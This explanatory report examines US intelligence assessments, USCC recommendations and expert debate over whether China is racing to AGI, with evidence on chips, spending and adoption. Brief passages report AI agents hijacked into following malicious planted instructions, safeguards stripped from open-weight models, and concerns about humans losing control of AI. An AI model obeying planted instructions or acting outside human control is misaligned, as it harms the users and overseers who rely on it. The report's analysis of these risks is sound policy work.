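# US Security Agencies, General AI and the Perceived Threat from China

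## What US security agencies have said about AI, general AI and China

Artificial intelligence (AI) is central to the rivalry between the United States and China. American defence and intelligence bodies use AI, report to Congress on Chinese progress, and in a few cases plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. They do not know whether AGI is near, whether the Chinese government wants to build it, or how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

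US intelligence agencies have told Congress that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Leading in AI is different from reaching AGI, and the agencies' 2026 report to Congress does not mention AGI. The term has entered Washington's debate mostly through Congress and its advisers.

### Who makes up the security establishment

The American security establishment consists of the defence department, the intelligence agencies, the congressional committees that oversee them, and the commissions and research institutes that advise them.

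The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the eighteen organisations of the Intelligence Community (IC). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyses information of every kind. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces, and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Both agencies belong to the Department of Defense, usually called the Pentagon. The department also buys and deploys its own AI systems.

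The armed services committees in Congress write the yearly defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy. Congress used one such bill to make the Pentagon create an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose remit includes AGI. The intelligence committees oversee the agencies and hear their annual threat briefing. Tulsi Gabbard gave that briefing to the Senate committee on 18 March 2026 as Director of National Intelligence, alongside the heads of the CIA, FBI, DIA and NSA. She told senators that it conveyed the IC's assessment, not her personal opinion (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). She briefed the House committee the next day (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

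The advisers have no authority over policy, though some have a lot of influence. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000. Party leaders in both chambers choose its twelve members, who publish a yearly report with recommendations that Congress can ignore. RAND is a non-profit research institute that does much of its work under contract to the Pentagon and the armed services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, relies heavily on open-source intelligence, such as Chinese papers, speeches and procurement notices. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that specialises in defence policy.

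A published IC assessment is a judgment that the agencies have coordinated among themselves. A USCC recommendation is what a panel of appointees thinks Congress should do, and a RAND or CSET paper gives the views of the researchers who wrote it. A claim such as "Washington believes China is racing to AGI" could be based on any of the three, but it would be much stronger if it were based on an IC assessment.

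### What counts as general AI

In its 2024 report, the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI, which it defined as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across ..." and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition combines two different standards. A system that did every kind of mental work about as well as a competent professional would meet the first but not the second, since it would not outdo the best mathematician at mathematics or the best negotiator at negotiation. Many researchers would call a system that met the second standard superintelligence. A forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless it specifies which standard it uses.

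AI is a much wider category than general AI. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) describes AI as technology that lets machines simulate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy. A program that can only pick out vehicles in satellite pictures fits that description.

A country can therefore lead in AI without being close to AGI. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) rated Chinese firms as already world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. This lead was real and commercially valuable, but it gave almost no information about how close China was to a system with human-level ability in all areas. Conversely, one laboratory could build the first AGI in a country that was slow at diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a military.

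### How to read "almost certainly"

The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is the IC's yearly unclassified report to Congress on threats to the United States. The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires it, and ODNI's National Intelligence Council prepares it with the other agencies. The ATA uses estimative language, which is standard phrasing for how probable the analysts think a judgment is.

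Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence community's analytic standard, assigns a probability range to each phrase analysts use to express likelihood. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, and "roughly even chance" 45 to 55. "Likely" and "probably" both mean 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99. The directive treats an analyst's confidence separately, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning, so an analyst can call something likely while having low confidence in the evidence.

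The IC's best-known judgment on Chinese AI used the strongest of these phrases. In the 2025 ATA, the agencies wrote that China almost certainly has a strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The 95 to 99 per cent probability applies to the existence of that strategy. The analysts gave no probability that it would succeed, so the judgment is not a forecast that China will almost certainly lead by 2030. "Most influential" also differs from "most capable", because a country could gain influence by exporting cheap, adequate models to many countries while another country kept the best ones.

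High certainty about the strategy is also less impressive than it looks, because the Chinese government had published one eight years earlier.

### The 2017 plan and its 2030 goal

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, Chinese AI theory, technology and applications were to be world-leading, China was to become the world's *zhuyao* ("primary" or "major") centre of AI innovation, and the core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan.

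Some translators render *zhuyao* as "primary" and others as "major". Becoming the world's primary centre would mean replacing the current one, so the IC's talk of displacing the United States follows directly from that reading, whereas becoming a major centre would leave room for others. The target of a world-leading level favours the more ambitious reading but does not settle it. In either case, "displace" is the analysts' word for what the goal would entail, while the plan describes a position for China to reach.

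The 2030 target also concerns AI as a whole. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge*). In Chan's view, they want a general-purpose technology that will speed up many sectors, and the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" programme are both meant to achieve this. This is one expert's reading, and other analysts reject it. But the 2030 date alone is not evidence against it, because a government that wanted only industrial and commercial leadership could have set the same date.

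### The assessments of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 ATA listed AI as one of five technologies that Beijing was prioritising, alongside advanced power and energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. It said China aimed to become a science and technology superpower, but gave no separate goal for AI. A Chinese state-owned enterprise had signalled that it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI. Chinese manufacturers were making some advanced chips at the 7-nanometre level, but ODNI expected them to struggle to mass-produce cutting-edge chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the machinery that prints the finest circuits. The military was researching AI for missile guidance, target identification and autonomous systems. The China chapter used the date 2030 for space rather than AI, judging that China would probably be world-class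 in all but a few areas of space technology by then.

A separate passage on disruptive technology covered the risk that many actors could misuse AI, for example to create deepfakes, computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

The 2025 edition introduced the 2030 judgment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compares the three editions, quotes the description of China's approach as a "multifaceted, national-level strategy". It also notes that the 2025 edition focused closely on Russia's battlefield use of AI, particularly against drones.

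By 2026 AI had its own section, ahead of all the regional chapters. ODNI called it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that leadership gives the United States a first-mover advantage, meaning the power gained by reaching a technology before a rival. It described China as "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". According to ODNI, China had a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and growing foreign partnerships, and was using them to drive AI adoption at scale at home and abroad. ODNI was describing the spread of AI use here, and did not claim that China was about to produce a better or more general model than the American companies.

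The 2025 sentence on 2030 included "almost certainly", but the 2026 version has no estimative phrase. The 2026 report still uses such phrases elsewhere, as in its judgements that Chinese officials "probably fear" the effects of American missile defence and that Beijing "almost certainly" will weigh several factors before any use of force against Taiwan. Perhaps the drafters regarded China's aim as a matter of public record that needed no probability. The report gives no reason for the change, and it would be a mistake to treat the 2026 statement as more certain than the 2025 one.

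Gabbard's prepared remarks, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), include the 2030 aim. When she spoke to the Senate committee, she kept the line about the most capable competitor but left out the 2030 aim. The omission is poor evidence that the IC changed its view, because the written assessment still contains the aim and Gabbard cut and reworded other passages too.

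Some of AI's rise through the three editions reflects politics and presentation, because the topics in an ATA depend on what the government of the day wants to hear about as well as on what its analysts find. Gabbard said the 2026 briefing followed the order of priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. Defense One points out that election interference and disinformation, prominent at the 2024 hearing, had almost vanished from the discussion of AI by 2026, after the administration dismantled much of the government's work against them.

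Press coverage can make the threat from China seem even greater. Defense One reported that Gabbard had attributed an AI-assisted extortion operation in August 2025 to China, but in both her prepared and delivered remarks she attributed it only to "cyber actors".

The 2026 assessment never mentions AGI, and neither do the 2024 edition's passages on Chinese technology and disruptive technology. The 2025 judgment about influence does not depend on AGI. The closest reference is a 2026 warning that humans must keep control of the machines, which Gabbard expanded in testimony into a concern about machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Both versions are about losing control of AI, and neither connects that risk with China or human-level ability.

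In the 2026 report, ODNI identified a specific threshold for quantum computing, a machine able to break current encryption. It said that no country had built one and that early developers would gain an "extraordinary technological advantage". People who fear a Chinese AGI similarly argue that crossing a threshold early would bring an advantage. The report's AI section describes a first-mover advantage but does not identify a threshold.

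The ATA is unclassified and looks mainly one year ahead, and the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more in classified settings. The agencies may well have views on AGI that they have not published. But the published assessments do not discuss AGI, so they cannot be cited as a finding that China is racing to build it.

### Where views divide

Much of the disagreement comes from differing views of what China wants. The US intelligence community says Beijing aims to lead in AI, and Chan denies that AGI is the goal. Others think a government set on leading in AI would pursue AGI whether or not its plans used the term.

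Calling China the "most capable competitor" ranks it among America's rivals but leaves out how far the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. Analysts usually express this capability gap in months. A gap of two months calls for different policies than a gap of two years.

Views also differ on how much a country would gain by developing AGI first. ODNI asserts a first-mover advantage but does not estimate its size or duration. The advantage might be small if a rival could copy the leading system within a year, but even a short lead might matter a great deal if AGI let its owner pull steadily further ahead.

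The last dispute is over what racing would do. According to the 2026 assessment, the American lead in AI is "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". The same analysts went further on satellites. They wrote that sturdier American systems would pose a security dilemma, a term they did not use for AI, and that competitors would probably pursue new weapons as a result. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

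## The case that China could reach general AI first

Americans who want a race to AGI argue that China might get there first, and that the United States could never make up the loss if it did. They seldom claim that China is ahead. The fullest official version of the argument comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). In November 2024, its top recommendation to Congress was a crash programme to build AGI.

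In the commissioners' terms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI may arrive soon, since the leading AI developers are all heading towards it.
2. The country that has AGI first will gain power over its rivals and keep it.
3. China wants AGI and can get it, through its own research or by copying American work.
4. The United States must therefore get there first, and the government should fund and speed up the effort.

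Accepting this argument requires only a belief that there is a real chance that AGI is near and that China will build it, provided the loss would be permanent. The argument also depends on the assumption that an American programme would put the United States ahead rather than simply speed up China's progress.

### The USCC's "Manhattan Project"

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners chose as the most important. The first of the ten was that Congress should set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project, run by the US Army during the Second World War, produced the first atomic bombs.

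The commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. Congress mostly funds federal agencies year by year, which is awkward for a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take years to pay off. The commissioners also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority levels that the government uses to move its orders up a supplier's queue. A chipmaker would have to fill a DX order before any commercial order and before most military ones.

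The recommendation did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios in February 2025 that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. Kuiken expected the government to contract with AI companies, and said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also been contracts with industry.

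All twelve commissioners voted for the report as a whole, which also covers cheap parcels from online shops, biotechnology and Taiwan, so the vote does not show that they found the case for AGI equally convincing.

The USCC's reasons for the proposal were mostly about the value of being first. The chapter behind it, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), states that whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", particularly where there is a first-mover advantage. According to *Congressional Commission Recommends Manhattan Project Initiative for AGI*, Commissioner Jacob Helberg also said that rapid technological change has often shifted the balance of power. Helberg, who was also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, suggested simpler permits for data centres as one way to help.

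When the commission released its report, Kuiken said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government got to AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). The word "perpetual" is important because a country can recover from a temporary disadvantage, usually without a Manhattan Project.

The commissioners' chapter put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and described China's record across the main parts of the AI competition as "mixed success". But Kuiken told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

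By the time of that interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American investors and officials with a cheap and capable reasoning model. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, called the timing helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. He was relaxed about the lack of AI regulation and worried more that Americans would be "asleep at the switch" as China surged ahead.

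Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He accepted that there were risks, and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. That is a reasonable answer to who should own a controllable AGI, but it does not help much if whichever government gets it first cannot control it.

Three months after the report came out, Congress was mostly focused on a budget bill, and Axios expected work on specific AGI legislation to come later. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee, but the committee only considers policy, which falls far short of a funded programme to build AGI.

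Schriver and Kuiken have since become the commission's chair and vice chair. The two technology chapters in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) deal with existing problems: how China gathers and exploits data, and its attempt to control the AI "stack", the chain of products from chips to finished models.

### What officials told the Senate

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has also described the Chinese threat mainly in terms of present dangers. *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) is the transcript of a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on 19 May. Elissa Slotkin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked him to explain in plain English what would happen if China won the AI race.

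Michael first said that Chinese developers were copying American models by "distilling" them, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs to acquire similar abilities cheaply. He said the developers then removed the safeguards, and he feared that someone could use the resulting model as a cyber, biological or chemical weapon against the United States.

On weapons development, Michael said the Chinese Communist Party can direct Chinese AI companies to build whatever it wants, whereas the Pentagon has to reach agreement with American companies. He wanted those companies to help with physics, aerodynamics and materials science, to make American weapons systems more accurate and lethal. He also expected China to use AI for spying in ways the United States had not yet considered. His example was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American phone networks.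 AI could make such intrusions faster and deeper.

These are serious worries, but none of them depends on AGI, a term nobody at the hearing used. Copying is also an odd basis for the fear that China will be *first*, because a developer that advances by imitating another's models stays behind them. A defender of the race argument could answer that a close follower is still dangerous. Slotkin and Michael both put China 6 to 12 months behind, and a rival that close might overtake the leader after a setback, or might be quicker to put a copied system to military use.

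Slotkin compared the contest to the nuclear race and said that "who gets to the most capable AI first does really matter". She argued that Congress has to set limits on private companies because they are now making the advances in AI, whereas the government paid for the atomic bomb and controlled it. She also recalled that Americans did not trust the Soviet Union when the two countries began to discuss arms control. She was glad that Presidents Trump and Xi had apparently discussed guardrails for AI, and she did not want the United States to drop its own rules because China might have none.

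Slotkin then asked Michael about two decisions that she could not reconcile with a desperate race. The administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. It had also declared Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, a supply chain risk and told the armed services to remove its products from their systems.

Michael said that the White House was allowing sales of chips two versions behind the newest so that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology. He added that the total under discussion was smaller than the 250,000 chips in the largest American data centre. He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses such as weapons development and battlefield management, while the other companies had accepted all lawful uses.

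Both answers may be right, but they are hard to reconcile with the belief that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for good. An official who believed this would not want to sell China any advanced chips, or to lose a leading laboratory over contract terms. The decisions make more sense if the administration sees AI as a long contest in which market share and dependable suppliers matter a lot. The budget also fits this view. Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, said the Pentagon wanted to raise funding for its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, money meant for drones and other autonomous weapons.

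### Chinese models already in use

In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler of CNAS (2026) argues that the United States should judge the threat from Chinese AI by what it can do, not by which country is ahead. A Chinese model able to run a cyber campaign without human help would endanger Americans even if an American model could run a better one. Remler thinks policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

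Remler sorts the risks by the kind of power involved and by whether the Chinese state uses the AI itself or benefits as Chinese models spread abroad.

| Kind of power | The state uses AI directly | Chinese models spread abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Physical force, including cyberattack | Better weapons, planning and intelligence analysis | Hostile states and armed groups get capable models with weak safeguards |
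| Beliefs and information | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Models carry Party-approved views and open routes for spying |
| Economy and technology | Industrial strength and self-sufficiency | Foreign users come to depend on Chinese technology |

The right-hand column is mostly about open-weight models. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. American companies can monitor accounts on their own services and shut down a hacker's access, but nobody can do either with a downloaded copy.

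Remler's most persuasive evidence is on hacking. He plotted the best American and Chinese scores over time on CyBench, a test made up of tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. The Chinese models trailed by a growing margin, but they were still climbing towards the levels of dangerous ability he marked on the same scale. In June 2026 he judged that the Chinese models with published scores could handle simple attacks but needed human guidance for complicated ones, and that they might stop needing it before the end of the year.

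DeepSeek's R1 model correctly answered 38.6 per cent of the text questions on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. Safeguards were inconsistent across releases of Tencent's Hunyuan models, which at first refused 98 per cent of harmful biology questions but later refused only 6 per cent. Refusals recovered only after public tests had exposed the drop. Remler concedes that nobody knows how much such abilities raise the risk of an attack.

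He also writes that Chinese models are good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but that power demands, slow responses and jamming still keep them out of most weapons.

Some of Remler's evidence was old when he published it. He relies heavily on R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, although newer Chinese models were more capable and, in some cases, better at refusing harmful requests. Some of the dangers he describes are common to all open-weight models. He acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from American ones too, though he thinks Chinese developers start with weaker safeguards and test less. His figures on hijacking are more specific to China. US government testers found that agents built on DeepSeek models were twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

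His six recommendations are for gathering information and issuing warnings, which would be useful whether or not anyone built AGI. The Commerce Department, which had published only three assessments of Chinese models, would publish one within 72 hours of each major release and report on China's AI industry twice a year. The government's cybersecurity agency would issue alerts. Cloud companies would get standards for testing models from untrusted developers, the Energy Department would run classified tests, and the State Department would meet allies monthly to share information.

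Five months later, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, reached a similar view of the danger. In the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they announced the results of an inquiry they had begun in April. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models, and had received classified briefings.

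Their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, begins with Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two Chinese companies' equipment threatened American phone networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen believe Chinese AI models are spreading in the same way and will be harder to remove. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and the next customer may never learn where it came from.

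They found that American companies were choosing Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen attributed much of that quality to copying from American models, and saw the low prices as a deliberate strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds help cover developers' losses. Some licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

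One weakness of the comparison with Huawei is that a phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if Beijing cuts off later versions. China's leverage would come from customers who wanted the next model, and they could switch if a good American alternative existed. The chairmen's first group of recommendations is therefore about building one. Other recommendations would have the government find out which models are in use, share information about threats and penalise illicit copying.

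The chairmen's evidence on hacking is more alarming. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer put the model at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. As Zhipu's competitor, the developer has a commercial interest in the matter, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. Removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. If the developer's finding is right, Chinese models reached the threshold Remler expected them to reach in 2026 within three months of his report.

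The chairmen also cite a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made tool for testing computer security, running on a DeepSeek model.

In their foreword, the chairmen describe America as racing to build "Super Intelligence" and China as closing the gap with stolen work. The USCC fears almost the reverse. Its concern also calls for a different response, because a more powerful American model would not remove the Chinese models that anyone can already download.

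### Would the first country keep its lead?

The case for a crash programme to build AGI depends mostly on the claim that the first country to reach it would gain lasting power. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in five chance of AGI within ten years, and a one in five chance that China would then get it first unless Washington launched such a programme. The chance of both is 4 per cent. Many people might support a new Manhattan Project to avoid a 4 per cent chance of permanent domination by Beijing, but few would support one to avoid a 4 per cent chance of losing some export markets. If the lead would last only a year or two, justifying a crash programme would take much stronger evidence that AGI is close and that China is likely to get it first.

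The history of the atomic bomb gives little support to the idea that the country that comes second stays behind. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI will arrive but concludes that it would not automatically bring dominance. It recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which assumes that the second country could catch up.

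A lead might last if AGI could improve itself, or speed up research so much that the leader pulled further away every month. The disadvantage could then fairly be called "perpetual". Kuiken asserts this disadvantage in published remarks but gives no mechanism for it.

Kuiken and Schriver did not tell Axios what finding would change their minds. Kuiken advises against relying on the intelligence agencies, and if officials should assume that China may be further ahead than the agencies know, a reassuring intelligence report is weak evidence that China won't reach AGI first. Evidence that Beijing has no plan for AGI would not rule it out either. Remler notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, is pursuing AGI and that Moonshot and Zhipu have similar ambitions. He also argues that no Chinese company can refuse the Party. If he is right, the government could end up with AGI without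 having set out to build it.

Physical limits would be better evidence. Advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide, and Chinese developers could not reach AGI first, whatever they wanted, if they clearly lacked the computing power to train a leading model and could not make up for it by copying. The commissioners already believed that the United States led in chips and computing in 2024 and still called for a race, so they would presumably need to see a much larger gap to change their minds.

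The claim that being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage can be partly tested now. If rivals keep matching each new American model within months, even as the models become far more capable, that counts against the claim. The Zhipu result is one such case, at least in hacking. Believers in a permanent lead can reply that AGI will be different because it will speed up its own development. Evidence that AI-run research was not widening the leaders' advantage would weaken that reply, even before anyone had built AGI.

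## The case that China is not racing to general AI

The argument for an American crash programme assumes that China is trying to build AGI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers have a different goal. He accepts that China is competing hard, but said that its government and most of its AI industry are running several other races: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them, to put them into machines, and to make the necessary chips at home.

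Chinese developers care about efficiency because they have less computing power than their American rivals. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Some developers also store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. American companies use the same methods, but Chan thinks Chinese ones depend on them much more. Many Chinese developers give away their models' weights to win users. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese robotics companies can draw on the country's factories and its suppliers of batteries and sensors. The robot maker Unitree said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

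The state has pushed hardest on chips. Chan calls this effort "Manhattan Project-like", the phrase the USCC used for the AGI programme it wanted in America. Chinese-made chips took 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. The chip programme supports the sceptics' case because it shows what a Chinese national effort looks like from outside. Analysts can see the money, the targets and the company in charge, Huawei, but they have found nothing similar for AGI.

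Chan explains China's priorities partly by government policy and partly by the shortage of chips and capital. The balance between the two matters because a government preference for useful AI over AGI may last, while companies that work on efficiency because they cannot get enough chips may change course once Huawei can supply them.

### What Beijing has asked for

The State Council (2025) set out China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", in August of that year. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The headline targets all concern the use of AI. New kinds of smart device and AI agent are to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and China is to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The policy goes into detail on crop breeding, farm drones, elder care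 and housekeeping, but its targets include neither a level of model ability nor a date for AGI.

AI Plus does include frontier research. Its section on supporting capabilities calls for new model architectures and breakthroughs in the technology of very large computing clusters. A government racing to AGI would want both, but so would one that needed better models for its factories and hospitals.

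The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments hosted by Stanford University, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes that the plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. Only one passage comes close to mentioning AGI. According to the writer Johanna Costigan, it encourages the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, left the subject out. Costigan concludes that officials see general-purpose AI as worthwhile for researchers to pursue, but not urgent.

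The Chinese term in that passage, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. China's top leaders first used it at a Politburo meeting in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025), an article in the *People's Daily* later explained that the leaders meant systems that can do multiple tasks, rather than specialised ones. An American who reads "AGI" in a translated Chinese policy may therefore be reading about something closer to a versatile chatbot. However, an official who did mean human-level AI would use the same term.

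The sceptics accept that Beijing is competing in AI, but claim that it is not competing for AGI. Chorzempa points out that the five-year plan refers to "fierce international competition" and borrows military language about storming fortified positions. He finds striking similarities with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which also treats AI as crucial to strategic competition and favours open models.

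### Money, chips and the missing project

Building AGI with today's methods would probably take enormous computing power, so spending is a useful check on what governments and companies say. Chan told the committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. That is about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025.

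*Two Loops*, a staff paper for the USCC (Luong, 2026), gives a fairer comparison between the two industries. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the same four American companies spent at least $350 billion in 2025 and China's main cloud providers less than $40 billion. Bank of America put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. The American figure was therefore about 3.5 to 9 times the Chinese one. The gap was wider for the largest training runs Luong could compare. The American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

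A shortage of chips could explain these figures just as well as a lack of interest in AGI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate over the two explanations between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer says that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let them buy enough. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle. In the Skeptic's view, China lacked an investor who believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together.

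The Skeptic gives other evidence that officials had modest aims. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, the industry ministry put "AGI" in a funding round alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips each. An earlier state "megaproject" for AI spent about $300 million on dozens of separate research projects. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, roughly $28 billion a year, but the money was also meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. Regulators made Baidu wait months before releasing its chatbot to the public, which is hard to reconcile with a desperate race.

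ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially on government policy. It found no central AGI project and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. A secret project can't be ruled out, but it would need a large number of scarce chips that Chinese companies also want. The Skeptic's case is weaker where it claims that the bottleneck was belief in AGI rather than the supply of chips. Even if China has a million chips, they vary in quality and belong to many owners, so one laboratory could not necessarily buy that many. A developer might also reasonably decide against a giant cluster if it could not count on getting replacement chips.

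The debate also dates from early 2025, when no major Chinese AI start-up had a valuation above $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Investors have since shown more interest. MiniMax, one of those start-ups, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, though that is still very little by American standards.

ChinaTalk also concluded that "China" is too broad a subject for the question, because founders, officials and investors want different things. The word AGI can also mean very little. Zilan Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* (2025) describes "Way to AGI", an online guide run by Chinese AI enthusiasts that had attracted over 2 million visitors. Among its hundreds of documents, Qian found two articles about AGI as a concept, both by the same author and mostly about business trends. The rest taught people how to use ChatGPT, build simple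 chatbots and make money from them, so a count of Chinese references to AGI would include much that isn't about AGI.

### Why invention may matter less than diffusion

If Beijing has put adoption ahead of AGI, it may have chosen well. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains power from a new technology mainly by spreading it through its economy, and much less by inventing it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry. Ding found that electricity changed armed forces over several decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons.

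Ding applied this argument to Anthropic in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter in 2026. Anthropic had released a paper in May describing two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead in AI. In the other, China has kept pace and authoritarian governments set the rules. Anthropic wanted the US government to do more to keep advanced chips from Chinese laboratories.

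Anthropic claimed in its paper that a government could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding thinks this gets the history wrong, and that organisations have to change before they can make much use of a new technology. He cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redesign their own jobs around supervising it. An army or a national economy would have far more to reorganise.

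Ding also rejects the idea that China would adopt AI faster if the two countries' models were equally good. He describes a "diffusion deficit" in China and points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Other figures support his view. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, cites a Chinese state-backed think tank's estimate of 28 per cent for China against roughly 60 per cent for the United States. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in China were using AI in late 2025, against 28.3 per cent in the United States, though its data on China were less complete.

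These numbers complicate Chan's account. China may be racing to spread AI, but it was behind in domestic adoption too, and it may have set the ambitious targets in AI Plus partly because adoption was slow.

If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the case for export controls is also weaker. The controls slow Chinese developers now, when slowing them would matter less, and encourage China to build a chip industry that later controls could not restrict. Chan sees the same trade-off, though he would keep the controls on the most advanced chips.

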